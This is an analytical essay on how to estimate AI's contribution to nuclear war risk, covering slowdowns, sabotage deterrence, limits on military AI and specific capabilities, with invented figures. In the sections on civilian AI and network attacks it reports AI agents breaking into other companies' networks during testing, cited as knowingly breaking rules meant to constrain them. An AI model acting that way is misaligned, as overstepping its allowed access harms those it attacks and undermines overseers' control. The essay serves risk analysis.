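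The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies getting around existing controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that officials issued it on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. An estimate of the rule's effect on nuclear risk should therefore include any damage to US-China relations as well as the effect on AI.

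An analyst estimating how much risk the rule adds or removes can easily get the comparison backwards. The rule is now part of the actual world, so a baseline that branches off today includes it too. The analyst needs a baseline without the rule, in which Chinese AI probably develops faster. The slower world is then P1, and a negative share would mean that the rule reduces the risk.

### Slowing rivals by threatening sabotage

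Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose that states instead deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

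The threat would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply. After that it might bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Since each state would expect its rivals to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded, none would have much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the result to be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, though they don't intend it to last for decades.

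To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they suggest that states could build large data centres far from cities, make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. Better cyberattacks would also reduce the need for missiles.

The main objection is that enforcing the slowdown could itself cause a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI projects may become much better at resisting cyberattacks and spies, partly because AI can find and fix weaknesses in their software. Missiles might then be the only credible threat left. A state could also attack a nuclear-armed rival after wrongly concluding that the rival was secretly training a powerful model in a particular data centre. And deterrence works only if both sides understand the threat, which is harder when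 the technology keeps changing.

A rough calculation shows how much enforcement risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose that sabotage threats postpone the whole transition beyond 2050, removing 4 percentage points of hazard from the invented example, and that states must maintain the threats for 21 years from 2030. The benefit disappears if the threats add about 0.19% a year. A 2% annual chance of a missile strike on a data centre, with a one in ten chance that such a strike led to nuclear war, would add 0.2% a year. The cumulative hazard would then be 9.0%, slightly more than without the slowdown.

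Some of this risk may already exist in the actual world. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default situation between the leading AI powers, because either could already sabotage the other's projects. If they are right, P1 includes part of the danger from sabotage, and the comparison should count only the additional danger from a deliberate policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race also risks escalation, and say they can't determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of it.

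They also expect any slowdown from sabotage to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build advanced AI without huge data centres that a rival could find and attack. The transition would then begin anyway, perhaps between states that had spent years threatening each other. An estimate that ends in 2050 could therefore make enforcement look much better than one that continues to 2060. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests an alternative based on mutual restraint and resilience rather than threats of preventive war.

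### Decisions about the pace of AI

This baseline is useful for judging pauses, chip controls and agreements about the pace of AI development, provided that it slows AI progress in the same countries and by the same means as the policy would. A share calculated for a spontaneous worldwide slowdown can't be applied to a chip rule aimed at China, or to a pause enforced with missiles. The period studied should also extend well past the end of the delayed transition. Otherwise the policy gets credit for preventing dangers that it only postponed until after the period ends.

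Someone considering a slowdown should also compare it with making the transition safer at its present speed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, without trying to restrict its pace. Preparations could include making the US AI industry more resilient and learning to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the invented example, measures that halved the added danger during the original eight years would lower the hazard up to 2050 from 8.8% to 6.8%. That reduction is twice as large as the one from the fifteen-year delay, and it would remain in 2060.

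## Comparing with AI kept out of military use

In these baselines, companies and consumers use AI much as forecasters now expect, but armed forces don't. The hard part is deciding what counts as military use. The effect on how armed forces now operate would range from almost none, if the baseline only forbids software to order a nuclear strike, to very large, if it forbids all military AI.

### Three boundaries

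An analyst can define a baseline that excludes AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, from nuclear command and control, or from everything armed forces do. Each exclusion includes the one before it.

| Boundary | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the launch decision | Software that orders nuclear use, or triggers it without a person's decision | AI that detects attacks, drafts strike plans or briefs leaders; conventional military AI; civilian AI |
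| No AI in nuclear command and control | The above, plus AI in early warning, nuclear planning and the networks that carry orders | AI in conventional forces, including systems that could find missiles and submarines; civilian AI |
| No AI in any military use | The above, plus AI in conventional targeting, autonomous weapons, military intelligence and cyber operations | Civilian AI, whoever uses it |

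The middle boundary is the hardest to draw. Hirsh (2025) reports in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* that experts are most troubled by how hard it is becoming to separate decisions about nuclear targeting and escalation from decisions about conventional weapons. For example, software that sorts satellite images for a commander of conventional forces may also shape what a president hears about an enemy's missiles. One workable rule is to remove any AI whose output would reach the people deciding on nuclear use during a crisis, though this would cover a lot of ordinary military intelligence.

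The widest boundary, which keeps AI out of all military use, is far from the actual world. The American military has already used AI to pick thousands of targets, according to The Decoder, and may not have enough people to do this work without AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, says targeting withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. An analyst who assumes that human specialists would replace the software therefore needs to allow years for recruiting and training them.

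### Promises of human control

Only the narrowest boundary on military AI resembles declared policy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would stay in control of every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes steps that inform the decision, it covers early warning and intelligence, but the three governments promised human involvement there and did not rule out AI. The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

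Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. It still leaves the military free to use AI in warning and planning. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 states in favour and the United States and Russia against.

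*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel, which doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. Under a 2022 law, North Korea's forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and officers could carry it out by hand, but its provision for an automatic strike contrasts with the seven states' promises of human control.

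If states keep AI out of launch decisions anyway, the narrowest baseline is nearly the same as the actual world. P0 is then almost equal to P1, and AI's share of the risk is only slightly above zero. It is above zero because P1 covers future years in which a state might change its policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some state automates its launch decision before 2050, and that doing so would add two percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. This possibility then contributes 0.2 points to P1. If P1 is 6%, AI's share is about 3%.

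The size of that chance depends partly on how reliable the promises are, and there are reasons to doubt them. None of them is a binding treaty. Nobody outside a government can inspect the software in its command system, and even if they could, the government could replace it soon afterwards. Governments may also have few internal rules. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to bring AI into nuclear command and control. An unnamed senior official said the Trump administration supported human control over nuclear weapons, but Futurism reports that experts fear this commitment will weaken as Russia and China bring AI into their own command structures.

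Leaders' reluctance to give up the launch decision is a better reason to expect restraint, and it would probably hold them back even if they had promised nothing. This makes the small share more believable, but it also suggests that the promises themselves prevent little. Estimating the promises' effect requires a different comparison, with a world where governments never made them and may be somewhat more likely to automate launch decisions.

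Most proposals to strengthen the promises would include more states or add technical detail. Messmer suggests extending the agreement between Biden and Xi to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate statements if a joint one is too difficult. The Arms Control Association would prefer a binding agreement and talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop command software from taking actions that lead towards nuclear use. *AI and Nuclear Command*, its November 2026 article, also calls for turning the political principle into operational safeguards. Firebreaks would affect the middle boundary as well as the narrowest one, so they might remove more risk than another declaration would.

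### False reports and human judgement

An incident in spring 2026 shows how much danger can remain when people make every decision. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a false intelligence report, written during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

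American forces moved to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had generated it. CNN relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

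Neither of the narrower boundaries would have prevented this, because no AI system was involved in a nuclear launch decision and the analyst was working on conventional operations. The widest boundary might have prevented it, depending on its wording. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, so a ban on only AI built or bought for the military might not have covered it.

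Nuclear war was still several steps away. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten such boardings led to fighting between American and Chinese forces, and one in a hundred such fights led to nuclear use. Each boarding would then add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. That is small for a single incident, but it would matter if such incidents happened every year. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

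People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. So only the increase in mistakes due to AI counts towards its share of the risk. AI may increase such mistakes by letting one analyst produce more reports with less checking, but it could also help officials catch them.

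Slovic and Lin argue that AI can undermine a human decision even when it supplies accurate information. They base this on psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. In survey experiments published in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), researchers told nearly 3,000 American adults about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill two million.

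The researchers then showed participants both strikes together. Support for the strike that would kill two million fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information alone can't ensure that leaders give enough weight to the suffering it describes. They add that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. In one of their examples, software correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a sign of hostile preparations.

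The experiments didn't involve AI, and psychic numbing would affect leaders in every baseline. AI adds to the risk only if it makes numbing more harmful, for instance by hurrying leaders or giving them more nuclear options to compare. The second possibility seems worth testing. If AI made it easy for planners to produce additional "limited" strikes, leaders might find one of them acceptable for the same reason many participants did. However, survey answers from the public are weak evidence of what a president would do.

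Human control also protects less if people trust AI too much. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that the consensus on human control obscures the danger that leaders will have false confidence in information shaped by AI. It recommends that governments also examine conventional weapons and sensors outside the formal command system. This is another reason to define the middle boundary by who receives the information, because a definition limited to nuclear systems would leave out many of the sources leaders use.

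### What civilian AI still does

Even the widest boundary leaves several pathways to nuclear war open. Civilian AI can break into computer networks. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic systems unexpectedly entered other companies' networks during testing. A criminal group or a civilian spy agency could use similar systems to attack satellites or communications that nuclear forces depend on. A ban on military AI could make such attacks more dangerous, because armed forces would lose AI tools for detecting intruders while the attackers kept theirs.

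Private companies can also use AI to produce military intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Jing'an, a Chinese company, claimed to have used ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026. It also claimed to have tracked B-52 bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons, near Venezuela. American officials doubted that such companies could penetrate stealth communications but were still concerned. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) adds that companies posted details of troop movements on social media, and that the United States asked for the distribution of satellite images to stop.

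A general who had promised not to use AI could still read those posts. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the baseline bars armed forces only from running AI themselves or also from using the results of civilian AI. The broader ban removes more of the danger, but it's hard to imagine how any government could enforce it. It would also be odd to assume that officers would ignore a public warning that an enemy's bombers had moved.

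Rivalry over AI would continue too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Trump administration officials fear losing an American lead over China that they put at about six months. A ban on military use would leave that lead and much of the fear in place. Each government would know that its rival could adapt civilian models for war fairly quickly if the ban collapsed, so the country that was behind might worry about a sudden breakout instead of weapons already in service. If this rivalry is the main way AI raises nuclear risk, even the widest boundary may produce a small estimate of AI's share.

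### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make nuclear decisions themselves, which the narrowest boundary forbids. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included threats to an alliance, competition for resources and fear of a first strike, and some had a deadline.

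On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, so it could bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the change was unintended.

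Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to deter opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

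GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline might have concluded that it was cautious. Payne suggests that safety training may have given the model a high threshold for escalation that time pressure can overcome, but he can't confirm this without details of its training.

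In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark that produced much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real states as the decision-makers. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about what the state should do. Each question was repeated five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and every model chose actual use in less than 2%.

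Answers were the same in all five repetitions for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers given on behalf of North Korea and about 10% of those given on behalf of the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be strategically appropriate because states have different nuclear doctrines.

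Part of the gap between 95% and less than 2% arises because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. Each two-player game lasted about 16 turns, giving about 32 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it. The rest probably reflects Payne's deadlines, accidents and victory conditions, under which a nuclear strike could win the game. He describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial.

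Neither result is a probability of nuclear war. Both studies start from a crisis or conflict, so they don't measure how often states get into one. They also put the model in the leader's place or ask it for a single recommendation, whereas a real leader would hear from other advisers and might ignore the model. Neither study had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so there is nothing to use as P0.

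The 95% is hard to interpret without human players for comparison. If human leaders had a 95% chance of using nuclear weapons in a serious crisis, the chance of getting through three such crises without nuclear use would be about one in 8,000, yet they have got through at least three since 1945. So either the models are much more likely than people to use nuclear weapons, or Payne's games are much harsher than real crises. Only running the same games with human players could show which. The closest comparison may be a US-China war game by Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues cite. Its models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

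The studies are more useful for deciding whether a model should advise a commander. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt and restraint on the next is a poor adviser, whatever its average recommendation. Futurism quotes an account that military commanders in a crisis want help from someone who can draw on all the results of a war game, and an AI system might fill that role. The launch boundary would allow this use, so AI's near-zero share of the risk under that boundary doesn't mean such advice is safe.

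### What military restraint gives up

Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control would also remove its protective uses there, so AI's share of nuclear war risk could be negative for the middle boundary.

Even automated launch could benefit a state that adopts it, by making its nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that a threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and would break a strong norm against nuclear use. A leader who hands the decision to a machine has less chance to back out, so an opponent has more reason to take the threat seriously.

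Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective, using members of the British parliament and the general public as participants. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems incredibly dangerous, but see the result as a reason to expect that states will be tempted to build them, including for aggressive purposes.

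More credible threats could prevent some wars, because opponents would defy them less often. But automation would also make nuclear use much more likely whenever an opponent did defy one. The risk in each confrontation is the chance that the opponent defies the threat multiplied by the chance that nuclear use follows if it does. As an invented example, suppose these chances are 50% and 2% with a human in charge, so the risk is 1%. If automation raises the second chance to 50%, it lowers the risk only if it also cuts the chance of defiance below 2%. The survey found more willingness to back down, but nothing suggests an effect that large. Successful threats could also encourage a state to make more, increasing the number of confrontations.

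An automated launch system doesn't need advanced AI. The Soviet Perimeter system used simple rules, and a modern state could build something similar. A baseline that removes only deep-learning systems from the launch decision would therefore still allow a system like this. A baseline meant to assess promises of human control should exclude every form of automated launch, including rule-based ones.

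### How the number changes with the boundary

A wider boundary doesn't always give AI a larger share of the risk, because it can remove more protection than danger. In the table below, the actual world's risk is 6%. The dangers removed are net of the dangers from whatever would replace AI, and each row includes the effects of the rows above it.

| Boundary | Dangers removed | Protections lost | Baseline risk | AI's share |
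|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the launch decision | 0.2 points | 0 points | 5.8% | 3% |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 6.3% | −5% |
| No AI in any military use | 2.2 points | 1.2 points | 5.0% | 17% |

*All values invented.*

With these numbers, someone could correctly report that military AI accounts for 17% of the risk. A reader could then wrongly conclude that removing AI from nuclear command would lower the risk, when doing so would raise it from 6% to 6.3%. The real figures could easily have a different pattern, but an estimate for one boundary can't be used in place of an estimate for another.

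The launch boundary probably accounts for a small share of the risk, because most nuclear-armed states already say they observe it. It still attracts a lot of public attention. According to AI Frontiers, fear of AI in nuclear decision-making contributed to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moving its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. A government that wants to reduce the risk further would probably gain more from rules on conventional targeting and on checking AI-written intelligence. For example, requiring analysts to disclose when AI had produced a report might have stopped the operation against the Chinese ship much earlier, without banning anything.

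This baseline is most useful for judging policies that keep AI out of military use. As with a slowdown, the baseline should assume that the same states hold back as under the policy. If the United States and China kept AI out of early warning while North Korea automated its launch decision, the result would match neither the narrowest boundary nor the middle one. A state that held back could also still fear an opponent that used AI to hunt for its missiles.

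## Comparing with AI that lacks particular capabilities

The narrowest baselines assume AI develops as forecast, in both civilian and military use, but lacks a single ability. An analyst might ask how much safer the world would be if AI developed as expected but couldn't help anyone find submarines. P0 is the risk without that ability, and the share measures how much of the total risk the ability adds.

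"Holding the rest fixed" applies to AI's other abilities, who has them and how fast they improve, but not to the consequences of removing the ability. If AI couldn't find submarines, navies would presumably spend more on other sensors and less on decoys, and P0 has to reflect that. The definition also has to specify the level of performance being removed. Removing all help with finding submarines takes away small improvements in sonar that navies may already have, whereas the ability to find every submarine at once may never exist in the first place. The analyst also has to decide whether governments in the baseline know that the ability is missing, which matters a lot for submarines.

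### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and mobile launchers can survive a first strike because the attacker doesn't know where they are. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how AI might change that. Software would combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's surface wake. Underwater drones could patrol continuously and help track what the software found.

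Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains that to carry out a disarming strike, an attacker that had found the victim's weapons would still have to destroy submarines, launchers and silos before the victim could launch on warning, then shoot down any missiles that survived. A government that thought a rival was close to being able to do all this would have a strong reason to launch early in a crisis.

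James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make such a strike reliable. In his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and that nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an attacker had to destroy 60 submarines and launchers and had an independent 99% chance of success with each, there would still be a 45% probability that at least one survived. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

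The defender can also make the search harder. Fearon suggests using decoys and hiding weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. He relays a colleague's idea that ballistic missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies couldn't follow. He cites Edward Geist's argument that no computer, however good, could combine sensor data well enough for a perfect first strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Geist's broader view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective.

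Recent work on submarines mostly supports Fearon. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that states can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines. Horowitz (2026), in testimony on China's undersea programmes, judged that China wants to challenge American submarines but cannot yet do so, and called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

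Mobile missiles are more of a concern than submarines. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel systematically destroyed Iran's mobile launchers and storage sites. It argues that China's forces, which still rely heavily on such launchers, are much less survivable than policymakers might expect. Iran is an imperfect comparison because Israeli aircraft could operate over much of the country, and an attacker couldn't count on doing the same over China. Still, the evidence on launchers and submarines differs enough that an analyst should estimate their effects separately before considering them together.

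Pimpale argues against relying on countermeasures mainly because of their cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country with the missile shield spends ten times as much as its rival. AI could automate much of the engineering that makes military hardware expensive, so a country with a large lead in AI might build interceptors, satellites and underwater drones faster than its rival could build more missiles. But Pimpale expects AI to cut costs only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. In the article's example of a reversed balance, interceptors cost $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut. Cheaper hardware also wouldn't let the attacker test the strike.

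The more convincing reply is that fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Pimpale argues that the mere belief that AI may weaken their deterrents will give governments reasons to expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launching on warning. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears could make states quick to launch in a crisis. Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he sees mutual fear in an intense crisis as a more plausible danger and thinks the steps states take to protect their weapons may bring new risks. So the two sides may disagree more about whether a disarming strike could work than about the risk of nuclear war.

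An AI capability can raise the risk of nuclear war both directly and through fear of it, which affects what the baseline has to remove. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the actual world's risk of nuclear war by 2050 is 6%, and that there is a 5% chance of AI making a disarming strike feasible, which would add four percentage points to the risk. The capability then contributes 0.2 points. Suppose also that fear of it adds 0.03 points a year for 24 years, or about 0.7 points. AI's share of the risk is then about 3% if the baseline removes only the capability, and about 15% if it also removes the fear.

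Evidence that submarines are safe might therefore reduce the risk without any change to AI, if governments believed it. They may not, because the most relevant facts about submarines and sensors are secret. The Cold War is somewhat reassuring. Winter-Levy recalls that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. No nuclear war followed, though an American attack would also have had to destroy Soviet silos and bombers.

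### Attacking computers and communications

AI's ability to break into computer networks is much better established than its ability to find submarines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Pimpale mentions Mythos, an Anthropic model that has discovered software vulnerabilities. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks flaws found by AI could confuse it, delay it or reduce confidence in it.

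A commercial website is a much easier target than a nuclear command network. Fearon notes that states must already "air-gap" many nuclear systems, or keep them physically disconnected from outside networks. They could do this more rigorously and protect radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling communications would probably give only a temporary advantage, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. On this view, an attack on communications is most dangerous when the attacker can also locate the weapons.

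An air gap doesn't protect the people who operate the systems. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. One said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Several worried about the data that missile crews, engineers and their families leave behind through phones, apps and purchases. AI could use this data to identify thousands of people and send each of them tailored threats or false messages. Phones can also reveal where people are. Russia blamed its soldiers' phone use for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023.

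Shaw and colleagues show how much has changed by describing an Air Force meteorologist posted to Montana in 1969, who hunted for meat and ordered from a catalogue at most once a year. Foreign spies would have struggled to learn anything about him. His successors carry smartphones and depend on commercial networks even for medical care.

One interviewee described "digital decimation", an attack prepared over years that would disable 10% or more of a country's ability to retaliate. This wouldn't disarm a large nuclear power, but it might start a war if it happened during a crisis and leaders mistook it for the start of a nuclear attack. Interviewees also worried about attacks on the information that reaches leaders, a danger that military limits on AI would only partly remove.

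The interviews are useful for identifying ways an attack might happen, but they give no probabilities, and Shaw and colleagues say that they don't represent a consensus. The questions were also about AI combined with other technologies. Much of the danger would remain in a baseline where AI couldn't attack networks, because phones would still reveal locations and skilled people would still break into computers. Ukraine didn't need an AI hacking tool in June 2025 when it attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby, reportedly hitting nuclear-capable bombers.

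It's also unclear whether AI hacking raises the risk on balance. Fearon says the net effect is uncertain if both sides have AI that can find flaws, because each can use it to repair its own systems. He suggests that cyberattacks could even be "a mild force for peace", because a government that isn't sure its systems work has more reason to avoid starting a complex operation. That seems right for a planned attack, but in a crisis, a government that doubts whether its launch orders will get through might send them sooner, or give commanders authority to act without them.

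### Helping new states build weapons

AI could also add to the risk by increasing the number of nuclear-armed states. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race between a country's ability to hide a weapons programme and the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find it. On an arbitrary scale, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50. When the two are equal, the chance of detection is about 50%, and it never falls below 10%. Detection improves in two modest steps over ten years, while concealment improves along an S-shaped curve whose speed depends on AI.

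In the model, Allison and Herzog assume that states start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5% annual chance of starting one. The world has discovered new programmes at close to this rate since 1991. They also consider the possibility that weak detection tempts more states to try, increasing the rate up to fourfold.

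| Scenario | Early doubling time for concealment | Undetected attempts per decade, fixed rate | Undetected attempts, if weak detection tempts more states | The same, with large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

*Results of the model by Allison and Herzog, which they describe as illustrative rather than predictive.*

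In the first column of results, the model can't produce more than 0.45 undetected attempts, however good AI becomes, because it assumes 0.05 attempts a year for ten years and at least a 10% chance of catching each one. Most of the jump to 1.44 comes from the assumption that more governments will try. This is an assumption about politics, and Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the model simplifies it heavily.

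Allison and Herzog also disagree with more optimistic researchers, who expect difficult technology, missing practical know-how and weak institutions to limit the use of AI, just as they slowed earlier weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it well. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations.

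The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is still getting weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. A language model can't supply either, but it might help a state enrich uranium in secret. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues pointed out that fuelling a large reactor for a year takes many times as much enrichment work as making one bomb, so a weapons programme could use a much smaller plant. Interviewees also stressed that building and maintaining a nuclear arsenal is difficult.

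The limited-AI scenario is the model's closest match to a baseline where AI lacks weapons-related skills, but the match is rough because the scenario assumes that models stop improving at about the level of a capable graduate student. That assumption already looks out of date, since Pimpale notes that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Compared with this scenario, transformative AI adds 0.23 undetected attempts per decade at the fixed rate, or 1.27 if weak detection leads more states to try.

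Much else must happen before an undetected attempt leads to nuclear war. To illustrate with invented figures for war, suppose that every such attempt succeeds and that each new arsenal adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of nuclear war, for an average of five years within the decade. If the total risk for the decade is 3%, AI's help with proliferation accounts for about 4% of it at the fixed rate and about 21% at the higher rate. A longer period would usually increase the share, because arsenals last for decades. New arsenals might also prevent some wars. Fearon notes that nuclear weapons have made North Korea quite secure against invasion.

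### Why the shares don't add up

Adding the shares of several capabilities usually gives the wrong total. Suppose one capability lets an attacker locate a rival's weapons and a second lets it disrupt the rival's communications. In the table, one unit is a tenth of a percentage point of cumulative hazard, so the actual world's 50 units are a hazard of 5%. The middle column describes capabilities that reinforce each other, as these two might, given Fearon's argument about communications. The right-hand column describes capabilities that can replace each other.

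| | Reinforce each other | Replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard with neither | 40 | 40 |
| Hazard with either alone | 42 | 48 |
| Hazard with both (actual world) | 50 | 50 |
| Share from removing one | 16% | 4% |
| Sum of the two single shares | 32% | 8% |
| Share from removing both | 20% | 20% |

*All values invented.*

In the middle column, each capability adds two units alone, but together they add ten. The extra six units exist only when the attacker can both locate weapons and disrupt communications, so removing either ability eliminates them. Each capability's share therefore includes those six units, and adding the shares counts them twice. The sum is 32%, although removing both capabilities would eliminate only 20% of the risk.

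In the right-hand column, an attacker needs only one of the two capabilities to create most of the danger. Removing one barely lowers the risk because the attacker can use the other, so the shares found by removing each capability alone add up to less than the share found by removing both. Someone who looked only at the separate shares might conclude that neither capability was worth worrying about.

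An analyst who needs shares that add up can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each capability adds over every order in which the capabilities could arrive. In both columns this gives five units each, or 10% of the risk, and the two shares add up to 20%. But a government that removed one capability would eliminate eight units if the two reinforced each other and two if they could replace each other, not five. A government considering one ban should therefore use the single share, and one considering both should calculate their joint effect directly.

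### Whether AI can lack a single capability

Developers may not be able to build a general-purpose model that lacks only one of these abilities. Allison and Herzog argue that companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills are profitable, so a model made for spreadsheets or drug discovery also acquires some ability to work out the geometry of explosives. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, because a model that can find flaws to repair can usually find flaws to exploit.

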